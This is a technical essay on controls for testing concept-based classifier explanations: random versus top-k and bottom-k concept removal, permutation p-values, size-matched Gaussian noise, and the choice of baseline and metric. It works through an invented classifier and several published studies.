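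The average also doesn't show how much the random draws vary. There are 1,140 ways to choose three concepts from 20, and in the concentrated version these choices fall into four groups.

| Top-three concepts in the draw | Number of draws | Margin lost | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 680 | 0.15 | 3.20 |
| One | 408 | 0.90 to 2.10 | 1.25 to 2.45 |
| Two | 51 | 2.05 to 3.25 | 0.10 to 1.30 |
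| All three | 1 | 4.00 | −0.65 |

About 40% of the draws include at least one top-three concept, and these raise the average drop to 0.7275, even though the typical drop is only 0.15. Only one draw in 1,140 flips the prediction, the one that removes all of the top three. So a classifier can depend heavily on three concepts and still keep its prediction after almost every random removal of three.

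### Ranking on separate images

The gap between top-k and random removal is more informative if the experimenter ranks the concepts on one set of images and removes them on another. Suppose 20 concepts contribute equally on average, and their contributions to individual images differ only by chance. If the experimenter ranks them separately for each image, the top three will always be concepts that happen to contribute more to that image, so removing them will have more effect than removing a random three. If the ranking comes from other images, removing the top three will have no more effect on average than removing a random three. A gap on the new images therefore shows that the ranking reflects differences between concepts that persist across images.

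An early experiment in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* allows this comparison. It used Inception V3, an image network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and ranked concept directions for each class using training images. To remove a concept, the researchers zeroed the layer weights that corresponded to the largest components of its direction. For the first "lionfish" concept, they zeroed 204 of 2,048 weights. They removed up to five concepts per class and compared the effect with that of zeroing random weights.

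| | Training images | 1,000 validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before removal | 92.0% | 76.2% |
| After removing five concepts | 78.5% | 67.6% |
| After zeroing random weights | 89% | 73.4% |

On the training images, removing the concepts lowered performance by about 10.5 points more than zeroing random weights did. On the validation images, the difference was 5.8 points. Removing the concepts still did more damage on new images, but testing only on the training images would have made the gap look almost twice as large.

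The random control could be stronger. The paper gives one accuracy figure for random weights on each set of images, without the number of draws or their spread, so a reader cannot tell how unusual it would be for a random draw to lower accuracy by a further 5.8 points. Weights picked for their large components in a concept direction may also belong to unusually active parts of the layer. If so, some of the accuracy gap would come from deleting more activity.

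### Which concepts to draw from

The simplest pool is the whole vocabulary, but it can make the control far too mild. Suppose the invented classifier had another 480 concepts, all with activation 0 for this image. Removing any of these changes nothing, so the average damage from removing a random three of the full 500 would be only 3 × 4.85/500 = 0.0291. In the diffuse version, removing the top three would then do 25 times as much damage, even though every active concept contributes the same amount. That result would show only that active concepts matter more than inactive ones. Ozdemir and colleagues' comparison of ten top concepts with ten random ones in CLIP also depends on which pool the random ones come from.

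Choosing the random concepts only from those active in the image removes this problem, and the gap in the diffuse version returns to zero. The experimenter has to state the threshold for "active", since a low threshold includes many concepts with tiny activations.

Active concepts can still differ greatly in how strongly they activate. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found, in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, that language-model features that respond to a single word reached higher peak activations than other features. Deleting such a feature usually changes the model's internal state more than deleting a random one, and with a deep head the larger change could do more damage whatever the feature means. To control for this, the experimenter can pair each top concept with a random one that has a similar activation in the same input. In a linear head, any remaining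 difference in damage comes from the weights. Matching on contribution would make the comparison uninformative, because removing the random concepts would do the same damage as removing the top ones by construction.

Deleting the same number of concepts can move a representation by different amounts, so it helps to measure the movement directly. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev compared the rebuilt features before and after each deletion using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The median was 0.977 for the targeted deletion and 0.955 for the random one, so the random deletion typically moved the features further. Yet it left the detectors' average score almost unchanged, while the targeted deletion lowered it by 5.8 points. On the abnormal videos alone, the targeted deletion moved the features slightly further (0.983 against 0.989), but this difference seems too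 small to explain why the score fell by 10.5 points after the targeted deletion and rose by 0.4 after the random one.

When a model has several types of concept, the random draws should usually come only from the type being tested. *TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents a video classifier whose concepts describe movements, objects and scenes. Its model for UCF-101, a dataset of everyday actions, has 134 movement concepts, 1,103 object concepts and 578 scene concepts. Five concepts drawn at random from the whole vocabulary would include at least one movement concept only about a third of the time. The random draws have to come from the 134 movement concepts to test whether the top ones matter more than the others.

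The top concepts and the random ones should come from the same pool, because a few unusual features can dominate a ranking. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an example from the language model GPT-2. The researchers excluded 2.26% of its active features from the ranking, all of them aligned with the direction along which the activations vary most. The average effect of deleting one of the top 50 features fell from 0.0966 to 0.0130 nats (a unit of information), although the model had not changed. In Gemma-2-9B, a similar exclusion lowered the effect only from 0.0180 to 0.0152. Dropping such features from the ranking but leaving them in the random pool could make the random removals look more damaging than they should.

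The effect of random removal also depends on whether the random pool includes the top concepts. In the concentrated version of the invented classifier, excluding the top three lowers the average effect of removing three random concepts from 0.7275 to 0.15. Excluding them makes sense when comparing the top concepts with the rest, but they must be in the pool for the significance test described below.

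### Removing the lowest-ranked concepts

Bottom-k removal deletes the k lowest-ranked concepts, which tests the part of the ranking that top-k removal leaves alone. If the ranking is accurate throughout, bottom removal should do less damage than random removal, and random removal less than top removal. If bottom and random removal do equal damage, a few important concepts may be correctly ranked at the top while the rest are in the wrong order.

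Equal damage can also mean that the concepts differ little in importance. In the concentrated version, removing the bottom three causes a drop of 0.15, exactly as much as removing any three of the seventeen small concepts. In the diffuse version, top, random and bottom removal each cause a drop of 0.7275.

The meaning of "bottom" depends on how the ranking treats negative contributions. A signed ranking puts the strongest evidence against the predicted class last, so removing the bottom concepts raises the margin. A ranking by absolute value puts the concepts with the smallest effects last, so removing them should change very little. Ranking by absolute value is therefore better for checking whether supposedly unimportant concepts really are.

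### Repeated draws and significance

A single random draw is a poor control. In the concentrated version, removing three random concepts could cause a drop of anywhere from 0.15 to 4.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.81 across draws. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard error of the mean to about 0.08.

The experimenter should apply every removal to the same images and compare the effects image by image. Suppose top-k removal lowers the classifier's score by 4 on one image and 1 on another, while random removal lowers it by 3 and 0. The drops differ widely between images, but top-k removal lowers the score by 1 more than random removal on both. If each condition used different images, the variation between images would obscure this difference.

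Repeated draws also give a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the top k were just another random draw from the pool. If m is the number of random draws and b is the number that do at least as much damage as the top k, then

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why both 1s in (b + 1)/(m + 1) are necessary. If the top set is no different from the m random sets, it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places when all the sets are ranked from most to least damage, so its chance of landing in the first b + 1 places is (b + 1)/(m + 1). With 100 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, and a p-value below 0.001 requires at least 1,000 draws.

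Many researchers use b/m instead, which can give a p-value of exactly zero. With 100 draws and a threshold of 0.01, a result is then significant when b is 0 or 1, which happens by chance in 2 cases out of 101, about twice the intended rate. The error matters most when running many tests. Phipson and Smyth calculate that testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each would give about 30 p-values of zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. Testing thousands of images separately would cause the same problem.

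The formula is exact when the random sets are all different and none of them is the top set, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves for the equivalent permutation test. If draws can repeat, the formula gives a slightly larger p-value than necessary, which doesn't increase the risk of a false positive.

A small p-value doesn't imply a large effect. Suppose the diffuse version had three concepts contributing 0.25 each and seventeen contributing about 0.241, keeping the total at 4.85. Removing the top three would cause a drop of 0.75, only 0.0225 more than the average for a random three. No other three would cause as large a drop, so 100 random draws would almost always give the minimum p-value of 0.01. When the ranking comes from the same contributions that the test measures, a small p-value mostly confirms that the contributions are not all equal. The p-value is more informative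 when the ranking comes from separate images, because the top-ranked concepts might then cause no larger a drop than random ones.

The p-value also doesn't measure how much the result would vary with a different sample of images. To estimate that, the experimenter needs an interval for the average difference between top and random removal, which can come from resampling the images. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev report such intervals for their reconstruction-only generator. For one detector, targeted deletion lowered the score by 5.3 points more than random deletion did, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 22.8. We can be fairly confident that the targeted nodes mattered more to that detector, but the interval is too wide to tell how much more.

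### TraCE's removal experiments

Lee and colleagues used several of these controls. Their movement concepts are clusters of similar paths followed by moving points in the training videos. A sparse linear head combines these with the object and scene concepts to recognise actions. For each test video, the researchers ranked the movement concepts by activation times weight for the predicted class and set the top five or ten to zero. They then did the same with randomly chosen movement concepts. The table gives the flip rate, the percentage of videos whose predicted class changed.

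| Dataset | Movement concepts | Top 5 | Random 5 | Top 10 | Random 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiral SSv2 | 154 | 48.7 | 3.7 | 70.1 | 5.4 |
| KTH | 111 | 35.1 | 2.1 | 46.0 | 2.8 |
| UCF-101 | 134 | 15.9 | 0.2 | 18.4 | 0.3 |
| NTU RGB+D Mutual | 121 | 7.0 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 0.3 |

The direction of the gap is unsurprising, since the head is linear and the ranking comes from the test videos. Its size is more interesting, because deleting five of the 154 movement concepts changed almost half the predictions in Chiral SSv2, where paired classes differ only in the direction of movement, such as pulling something from left to right or from right to left.

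Lee and colleagues also plotted accuracy as they removed more concepts in top, random and bottom order. Top removal caused clearly sharper drops on three of the datasets, but the curves were closer together on UCF-101. They suggest that objects and scenery, which the test left in place, identify many UCF-101 actions. The flip rates fit this explanation, because removing ten top concepts instead of five added only 2.5 points. Dividing the top flip rate by the random one would hide this weakness. Top-five removal flipped about 80 times as many predictions as random removal on UCF-101 and only 13 times as many on Chiral SSv2, because random removal flipped almost none on UCF-101.

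The random control was probably too mild on all four datasets. A sparse head gives many concepts a weight of zero for any one class, and removing such a concept cannot lower that class's score. On Chiral SSv2, one version of the model used an average of 30 non-zero weights per class, out of 844 concepts of all types, and was nearly as accurate as the standard model. Randomly removing only movement concepts that contribute to the predicted class would have been a harder comparison.

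The same system can answer multiple-choice questions about videos. On two sets of questions, TOMATO and STAR, the researchers ranked the movement concepts by their contribution to the predicted answer and removed a percentage of them.

| Accuracy (%) | TOMATO | STAR |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 38.0 | 53.4 |
| Top 5% removed | 26.1 | 12.9 |
| Random 5% removed | 33.7 | 52.1 |
| Bottom 5% removed | 38.0 | 53.4 |
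| All movement concepts removed | 23.9 | 24.7 |

The 40.5-point fall on STAR overstates how much the model lost. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would give 25% accuracy, and removing every movement concept left accuracy at about that level. Removing only the top 5% pushed it far lower. This deletion probably removed the support for the predicted answer but left the evidence for the other answers in place, so the model chose wrong answers more often than guessing would.

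The bottom-removal result is also weaker than it seems. Accuracy stayed exactly the same on both sets after the researchers removed the bottom 80% of the movement concepts, but this mostly reflects how the system scores answers. It scores each answer using only its five strongest matches of each type, so at most five movement concepts can contribute to the predicted answer. TOMATO has 70 movement concepts and STAR has 274, and on both sets the bottom 80% contributed nothing to that answer's score. The scoring rule may also help explain why accuracy fell much further on STAR than on TOMATO, since 5% is about 14 concepts on STAR, enough to remove all five, but only three or four on TOMATO.

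The most convincing experiment chose concepts by meaning instead of contribution. Lee and colleagues gave every movement concept a fixed direction, based on the most typical path in its training cluster. For each test video, they removed equal numbers of concepts for the true direction of movement, concepts for the opposite direction, or random concepts other than those for the true direction. When a pool held more concepts than they needed, they sampled from it 100 times. Choosing concepts this way doesn't guarantee that they have large contributions, so the test could have failed.

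On 572 Chiral SSv2 videos, removing concepts for the correct direction of movement lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 56.9% and made 30.1% of the initially correct predictions wrong. Removing opposite-direction or random concepts raised accuracy by about one point and made fewer than 4% of the initially correct predictions wrong. This is good evidence that the model uses concepts for the true direction. The opposite-direction result also makes it unlikely that removing just any group of related movement concepts would have the same effect.

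The same test on TOMATO gave a similar drop, from 46.4% to 23.9%, but it used only 28 videos, and the model had answered 13 of them correctly before any concepts were removed. Each video accounts for 3.6 points, so the 7.6-point gain from removing opposite-direction concepts amounts to about two videos. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.4 points for the correct-direction result, but this measures variation between the 100 draws on the same 28 videos. The uncertainty in the starting accuracy alone is about nine points because the sample is so small, and more draws would not reduce it.

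## Adding Gaussian noise to concept activations

Unlike removal, noise insertion keeps every concept but makes its value slightly wrong. For each concept, the experimenter draws a random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ and adds it to that concept's activation.

Some predictions change after almost any disturbance, often because the two leading classes were nearly tied. Removing the top three concepts will probably flip these predictions, but so might many other changes. Adding noise gives an estimate of how easily predictions change in general.

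### Noise in a linear head

Suppose the margin is m and concept i has margin weight wᵢ. Adding noise εᵢ to each activation changes the margin to

m + w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + wₙεₙ

Each term wᵢεᵢ is normal with mean zero and variance wᵢ²σ². The variances of independent terms add up, so the total change is normal with standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + … + wₙ²) is the length of the weight vector. With two classes, the prediction flips when the noise lowers the margin by more than m, so

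P(flip) = Φ(−m / (σ‖w‖))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With more classes, each rival has its own margin and weight vector. The probability of a flip is then at least the largest of the separate probabilities and at most their sum.

In the invented classifier, ‖w‖ is about 2.47 in the concentrated version and 1.08 in the diffuse one. Both versions start with a margin of 3.35, but noise with σ = 1 flips the concentrated version's prediction in 8.8% of draws and the diffuse version's in only 0.1%. When positive weights have a fixed sum, ‖w‖ is smallest if they are all equal, so concentration makes a classifier more fragile to noise, other things being equal.

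But sensitivity to noise is poor evidence that a classifier relies on a few concepts, because it also depends on the margin. If the diffuse version's constant were −3.38 instead of −1.5, its margin would be 1.47, and the same noise would also flip its prediction in 8.8% of draws.

Zeroing an absent concept does nothing, but adding noise can make it look present, and the effect depends only on the concept's weight. Noise raises the margin as often as it lowers it, and the average change is zero at any σ, so the experimenter has to report prediction flips or the spread of the margin instead.

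### Choosing the amount of noise

Using the same σ for every concept works if all the activations have similar ranges. If one concept ranges from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, noise with σ = 0.5 is large for the first and negligible for the second.

Multiplying σ by each concept's standard deviation across the dataset solves this problem, but it adds very little noise to rare concepts. A concept with activation 1 in 1% of images and 0 in the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Noise on that scale barely changes an activation of 1, even in an image where the concept determines the prediction.

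To compare noise with removal, the experimenter can give both the same squared size, meaning the sum of the squared changes in the activations. Zeroing k concepts with activations a₁ to aₖ has squared size a₁² + … + aₖ². Noise on n concepts has an expected squared size of nσ², so the two match when

σ = √((a₁² + … + aₖ²) / n)

In the invented classifier, removing three concepts has squared size 3. Spreading this over all 20 concepts gives σ = √(3/20) ≈ 0.387.

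### Why size-matched noise is a weak opponent

With σ = 0.387, the margin's standard deviation is about 0.96 in the concentrated version and 0.42 in the diffuse one. Noise flips the concentrated version's prediction in about one draw in 4,200, while removing the top three concepts flips it every time. Noise practically never flips the diffuse version's prediction. The top three concepts are special in the concentrated version, but comparing their removal with noise exaggerates the difference.

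A change of length r in the activations can move the margin by at most r‖w‖, when it points exactly along the weight vector. Removing the top three concepts is a change of length √3, and it lowers the concentrated margin by 4.0, about 93% of the maximum of 4.29. Independent noise of the same size points in a random direction, so with n concepts its typical effect is 1/√n of the maximum, or 22% for 20 concepts. Adding another 480 concepts with zero weight would reduce the typical effect to about 4% of the maximum without changing how the classifier makes its decisions.

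Removing concepts lowers the margin more than size-matched noise does, even when all concepts matter equally. In the diffuse version, removing three concepts lowers the margin by 0.73, which is √3 times the noise's standard deviation of 0.42. In general, if n concepts have equal activations and equal weights, removing any k of them moves the margin by √k standard deviations of the matched noise, because the lost contributions add up while random errors partly cancel. A gap between top-k removal and noise is therefore not evidence of concentration, and noise cannot replace random removal as a control.

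It is better to add noise of the same total squared size to only a few chosen concepts. With three concepts, σ is 1 for each.

| Intervention | Effect on concentrated margin | Concentrated flips | Effect on diffuse margin | Diffuse flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on all 20, σ = 0.387 | SD 0.96 | 0.02% | SD 0.42 | about 0% |
| Noise on three random concepts, σ = 1 | SD 0.96 overall | 0.8% | SD 0.42 | about 0% |
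| Noise on the top three, σ = 1 | SD 2.47 | 8.7% | SD 0.42 | about 0% |
| Removing the top three | falls by 4.00 | 100% | falls by 0.73 | 0% |

Adding noise to the top three concepts flips the concentrated version's predictions about ten times as often as adding it to three random concepts. The comparison is fair because both disturb three concepts by the same expected amount. In the diffuse version, the choice of concepts makes no difference. As with random removal, the experimenter should choose the random concepts from a suitable pool.

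Some experimenters may replace the activations with random values instead of adding noise to them. This is a form of removal with a random replacement value. If the replacements for the top three have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the concentrated margin averages −0.65, the same as after zeroing, but it varies so much that only 60% of draws flip the prediction. The expected squared size of the change is also 6, compared with 3 for zeroing.

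### Noise that follows the correlations between concepts

Concepts in real images tend to occur together, but independent noise perturbs each concept separately. To reproduce these correlations, the experimenter can estimate the covariance matrix Σ of the activations across the dataset and draw the noise from a normal distribution with that covariance, rescaled to the chosen size. With a linear head, the variance of the margin is then wᵀΣw instead of σ²‖w‖².

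Correlation between the noise added to different concepts can make the noise more or less damaging. Suppose "red head" and "crest" each receive noise with standard deviation 1, and both have margin weight 1. If the noise is independent, the margin's noise has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation rises to √3.6 ≈ 1.90 because the errors tend to add up. If the weights are instead 1 and −1, with the same correlation, the errors tend to cancel and the standard deviation falls to √0.4 ≈ 0.63.

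Perfectly correlated noise would shift all 20 activations in the invented classifier by the same amount. Its effect on the margin would therefore depend only on the sum of the weights, as the average effect of random removal does. That sum is 4.85 in both versions, so with σ = 0.387 the margin's standard deviation would be 0.387 × 4.85 ≈ 1.88, and the noise would flip each version's prediction in 3.7% of draws.

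With a deep head, independent noise can push activations off-manifold, as deletion can. In the earlier example, the margin is A + B − 5 × |A − B| and both activations are 1. Independent noise with σ = 0.3 lowers the average margin from 2 to about 0.3 because it makes A and B differ, which they never do in real images. Perfectly correlated noise leaves the average at 2. Correlations also matter when people correct concepts. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna et al., 2025) cites work showing that modelling dependencies between concepts can improve bottleneck models, especially with such corrections.

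Daniel (2024) measured how much the choice of noise matters in the language model GPT-2. He moved the activations in one layer by a set distance along different directions and recorded the change in probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over about two million tokens. Some directions were isotropic, meaning equally likely to point anywhere, and others were the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. At equal distances, the covariance-matched directions changed these probabilities far more.

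This helped explain a puzzle about sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's activations as sums of a few learned features. Earlier work had found that replacing GPT-2's activations with these approximations changed its output much more than moving them the same distance in an isotropic random direction, which had looked like a flaw in the autoencoders. Compared with moves in covariance-matched directions, the effect of the approximation errors looked much less unusual, though the comparison varied between layers. An experimenter who uses only isotropic noise as a control could similarly mistake an ordinary disturbance to concept activations for an important one.

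Daniel also found a problem with an earlier baseline, which moved each activation vector towards a random one. The direction of movement is the random vector minus the original, so the move partly erases the original activations. Moving in this direction changed the output more than moving in a similar direction without the subtraction. In the invented classifier, moving 20% of the way towards a random vector with mean zero shrinks every activation to 80% of its original value on average. This lowers the average margin from 3.35 to 2.38, so the baseline mixes the effect of noise with the effect of removal.

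### When activations have limits

Many concept activations can't be negative, and others must lie between 0 and 1. Noise can push them past these limits. The usual remedy is to clip them, which means setting any value beyond a limit to that limit.

Clipping negative activations to 0 gives zero-mean noise a positive bias. An inactive concept's activation can rise from 0 but can't fall, so its average becomes σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. With σ = 0.387, each inactive concept gains about 0.15 on average. This is small for one concept, but 480 inactive concepts with margin weights of −0.02 would together lower the average margin by about 1.5. The prediction might then flip because the noise slightly activated hundreds of absent concepts.

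Clipping at an upper limit has the opposite effect. If the invented classifier's activations could not exceed 1, clipping would cancel every upward error, and the average margin would fall by about 0.75 in both versions. The expected squared size of the noise would halve from 3 to 1.5, so it would no longer match the removal. The experimenter should therefore measure the size of the noise after clipping. If the scores come from a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the experimenter can instead add the noise before the sigmoid. The scores then stay within their limits without clipping, though their average can still shift.

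### The variable-star classifier

Yin (2026), in *Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3*, tested both noise and removal on the same kind of classifier. It assigns variable stars (stars whose brightness changes) to six types. Its concepts are 12 measurements from the Gaia space telescope, including the period of the variation, the star's colour, and R31, a ratio that describes the shape of the brightness curve. The head is a small multi-layer network. Yin rescaled every concept to a standard deviation of 1 and added Gaussian noise with σ of 0.5, 1 or 2 to all 12.

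At σ = 1, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 62.6%. Yin then restored one concept at a time to its clean value while leaving the others noisy. Restoring R31 raised accuracy by 7.3 points, restoring the period by 2.9 and restoring a measure of the period's reliability by 2.6. In a separate experiment, Yin removed one concept at a time without adding noise. Accuracy fell by about 2 points without R31, by 1.3 without the reliability measure and by at most about 0.35 without the period. Other concepts, such as colour, may partly make up for a missing period, whereas a wrong period misleads the classifier. The period does matter, because removing it lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when the classifier had to separate only three types of pulsating star.

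The rise fraction concept shows even more clearly that a classifier can be sensitive to noise in a concept it does not use. The Gaia catalogue has no values for rise fraction, so it was 0 for every star and could not help distinguish them. Yet it ranked seventh of the 12 concepts by the effect of restoring it after adding noise, ahead of amplitude and skewness. Training probably left arbitrary weights on this constant input, and the noise then passed through them.

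A concept's measured importance depends on whether the other concepts are noisy. Yin describes restoring one concept among noisy ones as mathematically equivalent to adding noise to one concept among clean ones, but this doesn't hold for accuracy or flip rates. In the concentrated version of the invented classifier, with σ = 1 on every concept, restoring the second-largest concept lowers the flip rate by 2.7 points, from 8.8% to 6.1%. Adding the same noise to that concept alone raises the flip rate from zero to only 0.3%.

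A random forest (a combination of many decision trees) using the same 12 measurements was more accurate without noise, at 99.9%, but fell to 30.6% at σ = 1. Yin counts this drop in favour of the bottleneck model, partly because the forest has "no repair mechanism". I don't find that reason convincing, because the forest takes the same 12 values as input and anyone could restore those too.

In another version, a network learned to predict the concepts from the brightness curves. Noise with σ = 1 lowered its accuracy from 92.9% to 52.7%, and replacing all the noisy concepts with their true values raised it only to 68.5%. Yin reports that this recovered 73.7% of the lost accuracy, but that figure is the corrected accuracy divided by the original accuracy (68.5/92.9). The correction regained 15.8 of the 40.2 points lost, or about 39%. The head had learned to use the network's own concept predictions,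 which differed from the true values, so the clean baseline for measuring the effect of noise has to be the model's original activations.

### Random corruption of concept scores

Other experiments disturb concept scores without Gaussian noise. In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) corrupted 0% to 50% of the concepts in each test image. They moved each selected score to a random value on the other side of 0.5 and averaged the accuracy over 100 repeats. They compared a linear head (logistic regression) with a classifier that stores a prototype (a list of zeros and ones) for each class and picks the class whose prototype is closest to the concept scores.

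Without noise, logistic regression was 76.5% accurate on the bird data and the prototype classifier was 76.0% accurate. With noise added, the prototype classifier was more accurate on this dataset and two others, one of skin lesions and one of everyday objects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large weights in logistic regression amplify errors in a few concepts.

The linear analysis supports this explanation. A score c is at distance c from a prototype value of 0 and 1 − c from a value of 1. Raising c by 0.1 therefore changes the difference between two classes' distances by 0.2 if their prototypes have different values for that concept, and leaves it unchanged if the values are the same. The prototype classifier is effectively a linear head whose non-zero margin weights all have the same size, much like the diffuse version of the invented classifier.

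However, this corruption is harsher than Gaussian noise because it always pushes a score towards the wrong answer. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.25 on average, while unclipped Gaussian noise would leave the average at 0.9. In effect, the experiment removes random concepts and adds some evidence for their opposites.

### Removal and random additions in one model

In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) came close to running all three interventions, but used fixed additions instead of Gaussian noise. Like EZPC, their model multiplies an image's concept activations by those of a written label, but adds up only the five largest products for each class. They removed either the top contributing concepts or the same number chosen at random from the concepts that contributed to the prediction.

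In a separate experiment, they raised the activation of every concept that an automatic detector had labelled as present in the image. They added half the 90th percentile of the model's positive activations to each one. As a control, they shuffled which concepts were raised, keeping the number per image the same, and repeated the shuffle with five random seeds.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | CUB birds |
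|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Top three concepts removed | 12.9 | 7.6 |
| Three random contributing concepts removed | 47.8 | 27.2 |
| Additions to labelled concepts | 87.1 | 83.2 |
| Same additions to shuffled concepts | 81.1 | 53.5 |

The gap between correct and shuffled additions was 6.0 points on ImageNet (95% interval 5.7 to 6.2) and 29.6 points on CUB (95% interval 28.5 to 30.8), so the effect of an addition depends on which concept receives it. It also depends on the size of the addition, since additions four times as large lowered accuracy below the starting level on both datasets, even when they went to the labelled concepts.

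The gain from correct additions is weaker evidence that the concepts match their names. When the researchers labelled the training images, the detector searched each image only for concepts listed for its true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, the additions partly revealed the true class.

The shuffled additions lowered accuracy by less than one point on ImageNet and by 23 points on CUB. A likely reason is that ImageNet's 4,751 concepts cover a thousand very different classes, so a random concept seldom raises the score of a closely competing class, whereas CUB's 370 concepts all describe birds. Removing three random contributing concepts lowered ImageNet accuracy by 34 points. Most of the shuffled additions on ImageNet probably went to concepts that had little to do with the leading classes, so using them as the only control would make the model look almost unaffected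 by random changes.

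## Measuring the effect against the baseline prediction

The experimenter measures the effect of an intervention by comparing the output before it with the output after it. The same removal can seem to have a large or negligible effect, depending on which output the experimenter uses as "before", what they measure, and what they compare the difference to.

### Which output to start from

The baseline should be the concept-based output, because the network's own output may differ from it before any concepts are removed. Suppose the diffuse version of the invented classifier approximates some network. The approximation's margin for the image is 3.35, and removing three concepts lowers it to 2.62, a drop of 0.73. If the network's margin is 3.75, measuring from there gives a drop of 1.13, but 0.40 of that gap existed before the removal. If the network's margin is 3.0, the drop appears to be only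 0.38, about half the real effect.

Subtracting the random drop from the top-k drop cancels the approximation error, because both drops contain it, but taking their ratio does not. In the concentrated version, removing the top three concepts lowers the margin 5.5 times as much as removing a random three, but an extra 0.40 in both drops would reduce this ratio to 3.9. Approximation error also affects flip rates measured against CLIP. Ozdemir and colleagues report that EZPC picks the same class as CLIP for about 93% of ImageNet-100 images, so the flip rate would be about 7% with no concepts removed.

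When the experimenter edits a network's activations directly, the right baseline is the original network's output. *Contrastive Concept Importance* uses this baseline for one of its methods, which subtracts a concept's direction from the original activations. Its other method changes the concept coefficients and rebuilds the activations from them. Rebuilding loses information, so the baseline for that method is the network's output on activations rebuilt from the unchanged coefficients.

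The experimenter should still report the approximation error separately. The share of images on which the two models predict the same class is not enough. In Kumar and Ahuja's test with random importance scores, the rebuilt output misplaced most of the probability but still picked the network's class for 97.5% of images. They recommend measuring the error in both probabilities and scores. Probability errors are easy to interpret, but they can be small even when the approximation is right only about the predicted class. Score errors count every class equally, but their scale varies between models.

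### Scores, margins and probabilities

The simplest measure is the score drop, which is the predicted class's score before the intervention minus its score afterwards. It doesn't depend on the other classes' scores, so it can be large even when the decision is far from changing, as with the two red birds whose scores both fell by 1.8.

The margin drop, m − m′, takes the closest rival into account, where m is the margin before the intervention and m′ is the margin after it. The experimenter has to decide whether to calculate m′ against the original runner-up or against the strongest rival after the intervention. In the example with the two red birds, deleting "red head" leaves the cardinal's margin over the tanager, the original runner-up, at 0.8. The drop is therefore zero, even if the blue jay's score rises above the cardinal's. The original runner-up is better for studying why the classifier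 chose one class over another, and the strongest rival is better for checking whether the prediction survives.

Many researchers report the drop in the predicted class's probability, p − p′, because a probability is easy to understand. But probability saturates near 100%. In the concentrated version, removing the top three concepts lowers the margin by 4.0 and the probability from 96.6% to 34.3%. If the margin had started at 8, the same drop would have lowered the probability only from 99.97% to 98.2%. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires a score increase of 9.22.

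The choice between probabilities and scores can change which part of a model seems important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) replaced activations in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. The ratio expressing how strongly the effect fell on the last token of a fact's subject was 4.33 when measured with probability and 1.22 with the difference between two scores.

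One remedy is to convert the probability into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper limit. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) does this to choose between crops of an image when several have probabilities close to 100%. The softmax function divides the exponential of each class's score by the sum of all the exponentials. That sum cancels when p is divided by 1 − p, which leaves

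log-odds of class c = score of c − log(sum of exp(score) over all other classes)

With two classes, the log-odds equal the margin. With many classes, the log-odds can be misleadingly low because the small probabilities of the other classes add up. If one class scores 5 and 999 others score 0, the margin is 5, but the top class has a probability of only 13% and log-odds of −1.9. Log-odds are therefore a good measure of confidence, but the margin is better for judging how close a prediction is to flipping.

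Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, used an image generator to remove concepts from images, such as the grass around a golf ball. They compared the drop in the class's probability with the drop in the concept's importance score and found a rank correlation of 0.656. A rank correlation allows for a curved relationship between the two quantities, but it doesn't correct for images that start at different probabilities. Saturation may therefore have weakened the correlation, since an image that starts at 99.97% can lose half its margin and still rank near the bottom for probability drop.

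### Counting changed predictions

The flip rate is the fraction of tested inputs whose predicted class changes. It shows whether an effect is large enough to matter for decisions, and it means the same thing for every model. But it depends heavily on the starting margins and ignores any effect too small to cause a flip. Removing the top two concepts from the concentrated version takes away 96% of its margin but counts as zero because the predicted class stays the same. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both the fraction of predictions flipped and the fractional fall in a score difference, and argues that the fractional fall better reflects an intervention's success.

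Accuracy change is the accuracy after the intervention minus the accuracy before it. This equals the number of predictions that become correct minus the number that become wrong, divided by the total, so new correct predictions can offset new errors. Suppose a classifier gets 760 of 1,000 images right, and removing concepts has the following effects.

| Change in prediction | Images |
|---|---|
| Correct to wrong | 40 |
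| Wrong to correct | 60 |
| Wrong to a different wrong class | 30 |
| No change | 870 |

Accuracy rises from 76% to 78%, although the classifier has lost 40 correct predictions and changed its prediction on 130 images. Top-k removal can easily produce such gains. If the classifier misclassifies a tanager as a cardinal, removing the top concepts, which support "cardinal", may give the correct class the highest score. When Lee and colleagues removed concepts for the wrong direction of movement, a small gain also hid some losses.

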